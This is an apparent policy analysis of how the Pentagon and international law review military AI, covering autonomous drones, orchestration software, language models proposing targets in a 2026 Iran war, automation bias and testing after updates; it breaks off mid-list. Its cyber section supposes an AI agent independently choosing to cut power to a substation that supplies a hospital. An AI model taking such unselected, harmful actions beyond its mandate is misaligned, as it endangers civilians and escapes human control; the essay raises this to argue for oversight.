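The dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a weapon operated autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator performs its strike missions. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had operated autonomously, which STM disputes. Inspecting the drone would not resolve the dispute if the same hardware can operate both autonomously and under human control.

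Tan believes the United States does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and he knows of no report that it has deployed one. He adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none has been deployed, since a restricted drone could switch modes without any visible sign.

The Pentagon could improve the test by considering how easily someone can remove the restriction. Engineers can leave an autonomous mode out of the software, lock it so that only the manufacturer can unlock it, or put it on a menu and rely on an order not to use it. If troops can turn the mode on themselves, reviewers could treat it as intended, and lawyers would also have reason to examine it. If the lawyers reviewed only attacks approved by an operator, a commander would learn little about whether the drone could lawfully search for targets on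 its own.

### Software that assigns targets to many drones

Armies that use drones in large numbers need software to coordinate them. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map drawn up by volunteers. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots, and helps units keep their drones out of one another's way. American manufacturers sell orchestration software, including Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND, for their own drones.

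Suppose such software detects a column of lorries, picks out six as military and sends a drone to each, with no person choosing the targets. Each drone attacks only its assigned lorry and does not select a target, so by itself it does not clearly meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. It does not meet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon either, because an operator must have selected the target and the directive defines an operator as a person. The office that bought the software can describe it as a data system, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Each office could conclude that its own product needs no senior review, even though the drones and software together find and attack targets without a person.

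One reading of the directive would close this gap. Its definition of "weapon system", taken from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, covers one or more weapons "with all related equipment". On that reading, the drones and the software that commands them form one autonomous weapon system, which needs both senior and legal review. This is the better reading because it is based on what the equipment does in an attack. But it closes the gap only if somebody examines the two programmes together.

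Bondar and Mande would settle the point by defining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", in a munition or in the software that commands one, that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". They reason that the lethal decision is moving from the drone to the software that directs it. If the definition covers only munitions, the Pentagon may carefully test whether a drone can hit a lorry while nobody tests how the software classified the lorry as military.

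An obvious objection is that this would cover too much. The objection is strongest against another sentence in the paper, which would extend the directive to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That might include weather software, or a program that plans fuel deliveries, since aircraft cannot bomb anything without fuel. Senior officials would learn little about the use of force from reviewing either, and they would have less time to review real weapons.

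The definition itself is much narrower. Fuel-planning software does not select or engage targets, and neither does a language model that cannot order an attack by itself and whose user must approve each proposal. The Pentagon could therefore avoid most of the excess coverage by adopting the definition without the broader sentence.

The word "capable" would still cover more weapons than the present definitions do, including drones restricted only by policy. It could also make a large program hard to classify, because the same software may display maps, manage supplies and assign targets. Reviewing the whole program after every change to a map would be wasteful, so the rule could cover only the functions that choose targets or command weapons, and the data those functions need.

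Tan would tighten the definitions without overhauling them. He wants the Pentagon to explain target groups more clearly, say where AI agents belong, and categorize weapons by how troops use them. He agrees with the CSIS researchers that rules written for a single weapon fit networks badly, but disagrees about how much of the text has to change.

The wording supports Tan's view, because the core definition is already functional and one added sentence, stating that a weapon system includes any software that selects its targets, would deal with the six lorries. Bondar and Mande have a better point about habit. Officials still tend to look for autonomous weapons among things that fly or explode, and a new definition would be harder to overlook than a clarification in guidance.

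Their evidence does not show that the gap has already caused harm. In their account of a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike, a commander still decides to attack, and they expect fully autonomous orchestration "soon". They are also inconsistent about how far autonomy has advanced. They write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. Even so, it would be sensible to settle the definition before the Pentagon connects thousands of drones to one program.

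CSIS also wants a single institution to take charge of American orchestration software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If that command managed both the drones and the software, it would be harder to avoid review of either by pointing to the other.

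### A language model that proposes targets

A language model that searches intelligence reports and suggests targets has no weapon of its own, so it needs no senior review if a person decides what to attack. It also falls outside the directive's requirement for legal review, which applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Article 36 is more open to interpretation. One state might classify the model as an office tool, like a spreadsheet, and not as a means of warfare. Another might conclude that a program that determines which buildings an air force considers attacking is part of its method of warfare. The second view is more persuasive where commanders get most of their targets from the software, because its errors can then affect an entire campaign. Lawyers could examine whether its output lets a commander distinguish civilian from military objects, and what the commander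 must check separately.

The commander's duties under the law of war apply to each attack, but they do not require anyone to test the software beforehand on out-of-date records or mislabelled buildings.

### What AI did in the Iran war

The most extensive reported American use of such software came in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. At a Palantir conference in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's role in the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans for the direction of attack and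 the munitions.

In the same month, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, a status intended to secure long-term funding. CSIS describes Maven as software built for intelligence and targeting that cannot yet direct thousands of drones. According to Stanley, it still does more than display intelligence, because it can match targets to units and weapons.

Reports disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, and did not directly create targets. The Decoder reported that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. NOTUS described it as reportedly helping to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. These accounts imply quite different degrees of influence,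 because a point of interest may never become a target and a suggested target may never be attacked.

A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds, but commanders may have had longer to consider each target, since many people could work at once and planners may have prepared targets in the weeks before the war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* provides better evidence of time pressure, reporting that Maven condensed hours or days of strike planning into minutes. An opinion article by Hudson says that Maven supported almost all of the campaign's 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from finding a target to displaying it on a map, so that figure shows how widely troops used Maven but not how many targets it chose.

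On the war's first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. A preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible.

The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still had it labelled as a military target. Satellite images showed that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. An American analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Twenty-five senators summarised these reports in a July letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The letter, which does not mention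 AI, adds that people reportedly reviewed the site several more times without updating the database.

These records show how the school could have ended up on a target list without an AI system making a mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people.

Later reporting gave AI a larger role. According to a September Bloomberg investigation, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review found that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with bad intelligence, old images and staff cuts. The headline of Erfan's (2026) summary of the findings, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, names only one of these causes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent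 intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The same investigation found that Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the site. A larger team might have noticed the playground in the satellite images, whether or not the command used AI.

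Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders also bypassed, for "expediency", database warnings that intelligence about targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim that staff were waiting for a warning that never came. Both could be true if one program displayed the age of a record while staff expected Maven to detect that the record's contents were wrong, but the public evidence does not establish whether that happened.

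The evidence establishes that American forces used AI in targeting during the campaign, and strongly supports the claim that old intelligence led to the strike. No public evidence shows that a language model proposed the school as a target. One reported finding is that people relied too much on software, but how much this contributed to the strike is a matter of inference.

This distinction affects what a review could have prevented. Testers who gave Maven old records and watched how staff used the results might have discovered that staff expected a check the software did not perform. If commanders saw clear warnings and ignored them, such a test would have helped much less, and a rule preventing approval until someone had checked the record would have been more useful.

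Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir has also given Maven functions that re-examine intelligence and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. These functions may help prevent another strike on a school, but they also give a hurried officer more reason to assume that the software has already checked the intelligence.

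### How far people defer to a machine's advice

Decision-support software does not undergo weapons review because a person makes the final decision. The protection this provides depends on how often people reject the software's bad advice.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two simulations, participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. After they gave an initial answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their answer. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. The participants were not targeting officers, and the task was designed to leave them unsure.

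In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Basic training could therefore make an officer more willing to accept a bad target, unless it also taught where the software fails.

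Professional expertise does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan into two groups and asked them to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could consult advice from a language model, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group given sound advice. This was a small trial in medicine, but as in target approval, trained professionals had to judge fluent advice under a time limit.

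These experiments show that human approval can be a poor filter for errors, though none of them reproduces a military command, where several people may examine a target and a lawyer may advise the commander. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. If the people approving them catch half of the errors, 10 wrong attacks go ahead. If haste reduces the share they catch to a quarter, 15 go ahead under the same formal procedure.

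Human approval can also fail when the approver checks a proposed target against the database that produced it. Even an approver who does not defer to the software will then miss an error in the data. In the Minab case, Semafor noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. To catch such an error, the approver needs information from another source and time to examine it.

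Armed forces could measure how well staff catch bad targeting proposals by adding known bad targets during exercises and counting how many the staff reject. The directive already requires autonomous-weapon programmes to demonstrate, before fielding, that people can exercise judgment with the controls they have. The Pentagon could apply a similar test to targeting software without classifying language models as weapons.

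### An AI agent in a cyber operation

Suppose a military cyber unit tells an AI agent to disable an enemy air-defence network for one hour. The agent looks for weaknesses, moves from one computer to another and decides which machines to shut down. It finds that the quickest method is to cut power at a substation that also supplies a hospital. No operator selected the substation. A drone that selected and bombed the substation in the same way would count as an autonomous weapon.

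The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so a cyber agent needs no senior review and is not subject to the directive's testing rules or its limits on the time and area of an attack. A jammer that autonomously attacks enemy electronics can also be exempt from senior review, but it still needs testing and legal review.

When the Pentagon kept the exclusion in 2023, Horowitz told DefenseScoop that the department did not think a cyber requirement was necessary "at this time". There are practical reasons for separate rules. Operators may have to use a newly discovered software flaw within days, before the enemy repairs it, and two rounds of approval by top officials could take too long. Geographical boundaries also mean little when one program may run on computers in several countries.

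Those reasons justify different checks, but they do not show that the existing checks suit agents. A human team that reaches a substation can stop and ask what else the substation supplies, but an agent will do so only if its designers have made it check. An agent may also attack many networks before anyone notices a mistake. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether other Pentagon policies deal with this, since much of the work is secret.

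Legal review depends on whether the agent counts as a weapon. According to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, weapons that use cyber capabilities need a legal review, but not every cyber capability is a weapon, and the military departments' own rules determine which ones lawyers must examine. An agent that only copies files might not count as a weapon, but the case is much stronger for one that can shut down a power supply.

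For parties to Additional Protocol I, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by an international group of legal experts, applies the Article 36 duty to new means and methods of cyber warfare. Because an agent can write different code for each operation, the lawyers could not examine every attack in advance, but they could examine which networks the agent may enter, which effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask a person.

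Bondar and Mande's proposed definition would fit the substation attack, since it covers an agent that selects and engages targets by itself. But it would have no effect on cyber agents unless the Pentagon also removed or narrowed the exclusion. Narrowing it may be easier. The Pentagon could keep ordinary cyber tools under their separate policies and require an equivalent of the senior review for agents that can choose their own targets and cause physical damage.

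The exclusion also needs a clear limit where cyber and conventional weapons overlap. An agent that breaks into an enemy radar is clearly a cyber capability. If the same agent then chooses targets for American drones, it is acting as orchestration software, and its programme office should not be able to avoid senior review by calling it a cyber tool.

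## When a change to an approved system calls for a new review

Officials approve a weapon based on tests of one version, used in a particular way against an enemy with particular defences. Any of these can change once troops have the weapon. A change to an approved system or its use is significant if it is large enough that the earlier approval may no longer hold. An army that overlooks significant changes will use weapons that nobody has reviewed in their current form. But if it treats every change as significant, troops may wait months for an update they need within hours.

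### How an approved system changes

Suppose the Pentagon has approved a loitering munition that searches an area for mobile air-defence launchers, and engineers then update its software. If the munition recognises vehicles with a neural network, the update may consist only of new weights, the numbers a network learns in training, which determine how it responds to an image. New weights can have unintended effects. Training the network to recognise launchers under snow might make it worse at telling a launcher from a fuel lorry, and the engineers would probably discover this only by testing the network on fuel lorries.

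Some weapons could also learn during use. A reusable drone might adjust its weights after each mission, and because every drone flies different missions, copies of one approved weapon could each become slightly different. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, learning after activation can leave users unable to predict what a weapon will do, which may make it indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful. An army can avoid most of this problem by keeping the weights fixed in the field, collecting the drones' recordings and retraining the network at a depot. Testers can then examine the retrained network before release, as they would any other software update.

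A new mission, target type, environment or enemy countermeasure can undermine an approval even if the weapon itself has not changed. In the Red Cross's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, Lawand (2006) explains that a state has to examine a weapon's "normal or expected use" and need not foresee every possible misuse. A weapon may pass the review for one use and fail it for another. If troops start using it in a way the lawyers did not consider, the review does not cover that use.

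*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. Tests show it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve it with conditions on its use. If its unit then moved to the mountains in winter, the vehicle would be outside those conditions without any change to its hardware or software.

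The effect can be large. Suppose the munition fails in 0.5 per cent of attacks when satellite navigation works and in 5 per cent when the enemy jams it. If testers jammed one attack in ten, the overall failure rate in the trials would be 0.95 per cent, just within a limit of 1 per cent. If the enemy later jams half of all attacks, the same munition will fail 2.75 per cent of the time.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army officers Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers considered at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons no longer recognise them as military targets, so engineers have to update the software. Until they do, the weapons will fail to recognise tanks, but they will not necessarily be more dangerous to civilians.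 The update might make them more dangerous, because software retrained to accept tanks with irregular outlines could also accept a tractor pulling a trailer of tyres.

Other deceptions make the approved software itself more dangerous. Buchan describes an attacker who changes how a school bus looks so that the system identifies it as a military transport vehicle. Continuing to use the weapon while waiting for an update could then kill the people on the bus.

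### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The directive has a different trigger for repeating each check.

| Check | What makes it necessary again |
|---|---|
| Testing | Further changes to the system after its initial operational tests |
| Legal review | An intended modification of the weapon |
| Senior review | A change in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures that is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval |

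The Department of Defense requires retesting to check that changes have not degraded critical safety features. Testers also look for new "operating states". The munition's states might include searching, tracking and attacking. If an update allowed it to go straight from searching to attacking, the Pentagon's director of operational testing could order new operational tests of the whole system.

The Department of Defense's 2012 policy required regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work, and tests of every new or revised operating state. The 2023 version calls for the "best-available" methods and requires tests of new states "as directed" by the director. This lets testers fit their work to the update better, but it weakens the guarantee that each new state will get its own test.

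Operating states are an awkward way to describe a neural network. New weights might change which vehicles make the munition go from tracking to attacking without changing the states themselves. The 2023 text also requires testers to identify "other relevant changes", which is broad enough to include such a change, but they will find it only if they test the network on a wide range of vehicles.

The directive explicitly counts changes in environment and enemy countermeasures as grounds for a new senior review. But it applies this rule to "modified versions" of approved weapons, and a programme office could argue that an unchanged munition sent to a new region is not a modified version. This argument would help the office little, because combatant commanders must still use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval. The directive also requires the service that owns a weapon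 to arrange monitoring for changes in its design or environment that require more tests, but does not specify which findings the service must report to the officials who approved the weapon.

The directive does not define "substantially" either. A programme office that thinks an update falls within the earlier approval can proceed without another senior review. The directive does not require a record of this decision, though it does require one for a claim that a weapon is exempt. If an office wrongly decides that a change is minor, a later reader may therefore have nothing to check. The Pentagon could correct this by requiring a short record.

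If the change is substantial, the weapon must go through both rounds of senior approval again. This is reasonable for a munition that will attack a new class of target, but poorly suited to an urgent software update. The directive offers no shorter senior review for such an update, only the waiver.

### Whether Article 36 covers modified weapons

Article 36 mentions only a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers generally agree that a modified weapon can count as new, but disagree about how large the modification must be.

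Lawand calls for legal review of both a weapon modified in a way that alters its function and one that "has already passed a legal review but that is subsequently modified". Read literally, the second phrase covers any modification. Twenty years later, the ICRC describes a narrower duty that applies when a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, this includes machine learning that changes how it selects or engages targets.

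Buchan would require a new review only after a "material" change. Software that passively defends a state's own networks would need another review if the state modified it to pursue an enemy on the enemy's networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not. The British Ministry of Defence has used a lower threshold, stating in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. Buchan would also require a new review when a state's legal obligations change, and Lawand would likewise review existing weapons whose legality a new treaty may affect.

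US Army policy is close to Buchan's position. McKee and Colclough explain that the original legal opinion no longer holds once soldiers have modified a fielded weapon enough to substantially change its purpose or likely effects. The Army's National Security Law Division must then review the weapon again. However, a broader Pentagon directive on the law of war requires legal review of all modified weapons.

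There is little evidence of what states do in practice. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Military lawyers take the Red Cross's interpretation seriously, but it does not bind governments. A government that never reviewed the original weapon is unlikely to review an update.

### Reviewing a weapon throughout its service

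Some lawyers favor iterative review, which continues for as long as a weapon is in use. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) called legal reviews critical for keeping unlawful autonomous weapons out of use, but warned that the lack of standard methods made them less useful. Buchan cites a later article by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, along with Australia's official guide, as examples of the view that review should extend across a weapon's whole life, but he rejects the idea that Article 36 requires this.

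Colonel Copeland, a lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, describes how this could work in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Lawyers first tell designers what the law requires. They then determine whether the weapon is lawful before it is used in war, and monitor whether it stays lawful while in service. Copeland also proposes a "functional review" of software that performs targeting tasks. Reviewers would test each task in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, and might find that the weapon can perform it lawfully in some situations but not others. At the time, Australia planned to try functional reviews over the next 12 to 24 months.

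Listing the situations in which a weapon passed review would make later changes easier to recognise. If the list covered open desert but not towns, a commander ordered into a town would know that the existing review was not enough. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, sees benefits in reviewing weapons again when new evidence of harm emerges.

Buchan is right that a state should not have to repeat a full legal review when nothing relevant has changed. But his examples involve changes whose effects are clear in advance. If a drone has learned from fifty missions or received new weights, the state may have to test it to find out whether the change is material. Buchan's threshold therefore requires regular technical checks on such weapons, even if most checks lead to no further legal work.

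Reviews during service also come too late if they cover only past behaviour. A drone that learned to attack ambulances could do so for weeks before its next review. Reviewers would therefore have to consider how its behaviour might change before then, and engineers would have to keep its learning within the range the reviewers had considered.

### Reviewing every change

The simplest rule is to review every change. Nobody has to judge which changes are significant, and a programme office cannot avoid scrutiny by calling an update minor. The drawback is the amount of testing required, which grows as the acceptable failure rate falls.

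Suppose the Army wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a munition fails in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successful trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers need enough trials for such a run to have at most a 5 per cent chance of happening if the munition only just misses the standard:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

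To show with 95 per cent confidence that a munition's failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a failure. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. If engineers update the munition every month and testers start again after each update, they need 3,588 trials a year for the 1 per cent limit and 35,940 for the 0.1 per cent limit.

A good munition could still fail this test. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, a tenth of what the standard allows, it would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. It would pass twelve monthly tests in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. Testers could allow one failure, but they would then need 473 trials for the same confidence.

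Repeated testing can also let a bad munition through. A munition that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test. A contractor who resubmitted it every month would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one pass in a year, so reviewers need to know about earlier failed attempts.

Testers may instead want to know whether an update is worse than the version before it. Suppose the approved software wrongly identifies 2 per cent of civilian lorries as launchers, and they want to detect a rise to 4 per cent. The approximate number of trials for each version is:

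n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Two values from the normal distribution are used: 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the versions are equally accurate, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 trials of each version. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, small differences take a great many trials to detect.

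| What testers want to establish | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1 per cent, with no failures | 299 |
| Failure rate below 1 per cent, with one failure allowed | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1 per cent, with no failures | 2,995 |
| A rise in false identifications from 2 to 4 per cent | About 1,140 of each version |
| A rise in false identifications from 2 to 2.2 per cent | About 80,000 of each version |

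These figures assume that trials are independent and resemble combat. If testers fly the munition past the same launcher 299 times in the same weather, they learn little more than they would from a few flights. An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the munition fails and use them as often as possible. A pass therefore supports an upper limit on the failure rate only for the mix of conditions in the trials, as in the jamming example.

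Testers do not always have to start again after a change. If engineers correct a spelling mistake on a screen, for example, most of the earlier evidence still applies. Simulation can make larger tests much cheaper, and the directive encourages it "whenever feasible". But if a simulator was built before the enemy put tyres on its tanks, its trials will not include tanks with tyres, however many it runs.

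### Reviewing only changes above a threshold

A threshold saves this effort by requiring a new review only for significant changes. The directive uses one for the senior review, and Buchan uses one for Article 36 reviews.

The size of a code change is a bad measure of whether a system needs a new review. An engineer might rewrite the whole map display without affecting any attack. Lowering the confidence the munition needs to attack a suspected launcher from 95 to 80 per cent changes only one number, but it might greatly increase the danger to civilian lorries. The Red Cross's criterion of whether a change alters a weapon's function or effects is better, although officials still need test results to apply it to new model weights.

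A threshold can also miss the combined effect of many small updates. Suppose each of ten updates raises the munition's rate of false identifications by 0.2 percentage points. None of them looks important, but together they double the rate from 2 to 4 per cent. If testers compared each update with the previous version, using 1,140 trials of each, they would detect each increase only about one time in twenty. They would also wrongly detect an increase in about one in forty harmless updates, so a warning would be weak evidence of a real increase.

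Testers can solve much of this problem by comparing each update with the version that officials last approved. By the tenth update the difference is two percentage points, and 1,140 trials of each version give testers a good chance of detecting it. The Army would have to keep a working copy of the approved version and run both versions under current conditions, because earlier tests might not have included the enemy's latest countermeasures.

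For the senior review, the directive rightly compares changes with what officials previously approved. For testing, it requires that changes not degrade safety features, but it does not specify which earlier version testers should use for comparison. Guidance could specify the last approved version.

Small changes in targets can add up too. Engineers might first add the radar vehicle that guides the launchers, then the lorries that carry their missiles, and finally any lorry of the same model. Each addition resembles the one before, but the last would let the munition attack a model that civilians also drive. Reviewers would see this at once if they compared the current target list with the approved one.

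The Pentagon could also set a limit on the total change since the last approval. For instance, it could require a new review once false identifications had risen by half a percentage point, or after a year even if no single update had crossed the threshold. A time limit would also make reviewers look at changes in the enemy's tactics, which do not appear in any record of software updates.

### Approving some changes in advance

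When reviewers first approve a system, they could also decide which later changes its developers may make and how they must test each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, uses this approach for medical AI. Congress gave it explicit power to approve "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI software two years later.

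The guidance recommends that a manufacturer describe the planned modifications, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If a later update follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software for new scanner models if the updated version finds at least as many bleeds in a separate set of scans and does not produce more false alarms. If an update fails, the company may not release it under the plan. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use and would need a new application.

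This approach avoids some of the faults of the other two. Reviewers do not have to examine every update, and developers know before they start work which changes are allowed. Developers also cannot choose an easier test after seeing the results.

Military AI differs from medical software in ways that limit the comparison. A hospital can often confirm a diagnosis with another scan or an operation, so the manufacturer can learn how often its software is wrong, but an army may never be able to inspect a vehicle it destroyed behind enemy lines. An enemy will also study a weapon and adapt to fool it, so a test set that remains useful for years in a hospital might be obsolete within weeks at the front.

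Patients also have more protection than civilians on enemy territory. A doctor usually looks at the scan and can question the software's answer, but no one checks an autonomous munition's choice of target before it strikes. The FDA is separate from the companies it regulates, while Pentagon officials approve weapons for their own department. Injured patients can complain or sue, but civilians on enemy territory have little chance of getting those officials to correct a mistake.

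These differences mean that a military plan should permit fewer changes and require harder tests. The idea still holds, because a slow review also does more harm in war. McKee and Colclough write that forces may need to update AI targeting software within hours, and that a central legal office cannot keep up. One of their proposals is a general legal review of the base system, after which lawyers in the theatre of war would review modifications.

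Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review AI on the battlefield. With an advance plan, they would only have to check that an update was of a permitted kind and had passed the tests set out in the plan.

A plan for the loitering munition might allow engineers to retrain the network to recognise approved launchers under new camouflage. It would not let them add targets, enlarge the search area or lower the confidence needed for an attack. Each update would have to be tested against civilian lorries and decoys that the contractor had not seen, and its false identifications compared with those of the approved version. After a fixed number of updates, the reviewers would assess the whole weapon again.

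The Pentagon could probably preapprove a range of updates under the 2023 directive, which requires a new senior review only for changes outside the scope of the earlier approval. Officials could define that scope to include the permitted updates. Each update would still need testing, and lawyers would have to review the whole range in advance.

No plan will cover every countermeasure. If the enemy uses one that the plan doesn't cover, troops may be able to keep using the approved version while reviewers examine an update. The approved version might miss more launchers, but testers will already have measured how often it misidentifies lorries as launchers. If the enemy has started to disguise civilian vehicles as launchers, that measurement is no longer reliable, and commanders should switch off the autonomous mode until the review is complete.

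## Matching the depth of review to the risk

Review tiers match the scrutiny each application receives to its risk, so that software for ordering spare tyres does not go through the hundreds of trials that a loitering munition needs. In the lowest tier, the office buying the software might test it and file a short record. In the middle tier, testers from outside the programme would repeat the hardest trials and a lawyer would read the results. In the highest tier, senior officials would also have to approve the application.

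Directive 3000.09 already matches review to risk to a limited extent, because it requires senior review for some autonomous weapons and not others. But it has only one higher level of review, which doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon. A fuller system of tiers would base the depth of review on how much harm an application could do, whether or not it is a weapon.

### What a tier can rest on

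| Criterion | What raises the tier | Whether officials can judge it before use |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility of harm | A fault could kill people or do damage that nobody can undo | Largely, from the intended use and the worst plausible fault |
| Number of people exposed | One fault could affect many people | Partly, because a successful tool spreads beyond its planned users |
| Time left for a person to intervene | The operator has seconds, or no link to the system | Partly, because exercises can measure it but combat may shorten it |
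| Novelty | No similar system has a record of use | Largely, by comparison with earlier systems |
| Quality of test evidence | Tests are few, unrealistic or old | Yes, but the evidence ages |

Severity and reversibility are the easiest to judge early, since officials know from the start whether software will order tyres or propose targets.

A person who can intervene lowers the risk only if they have the time and information to disagree with the machine's output. In a presentation recorded in the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued that false output from decision-support software does harm only when someone believes it and acts on it. Reviewers should therefore check whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

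When an AI system is new or evidence about it is thin, estimates of how likely a fault is become less reliable, though the fault would be no more harmful. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), a notice from the British military's air safety regulator, warns that AI may bring safety risks that are "difficult to quantify". Officials can often judge how bad a fault would be long before they can judge how likely it is, which is a good reason to give severity the most weight when they assign a tier.

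Even good test results become outdated. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. A review tier based partly on test results should therefore have an expiry date.

### The American framework of 2024

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) sorted AI by what agencies used it for. It prohibited nine uses, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

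One prohibition was conditional. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only if they had tested it rigorously and assigned trained staff to oversee the estimates.

The next tier covered high-impact uses, in which the AI's output was "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks to safety, civil liberties or national security, among other things. The framework listed seven kinds of activity that agencies had to presume were high-impact, including classifying a person as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about their liberty or safety. The list was not exhaustive, so agencies also had to check every existing or planned use against the general definition.

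The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, but it covered some applications that the directive does not. Software that proposes targets would have met the definition if commanders relied mainly on its proposals. The list also included certain malicious software that could spread on its own or damage critical infrastructure, so it might have covered the cyber agent that cuts power to a hospital.

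Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to:

- assess its purpose, benefits, risks and data in writing
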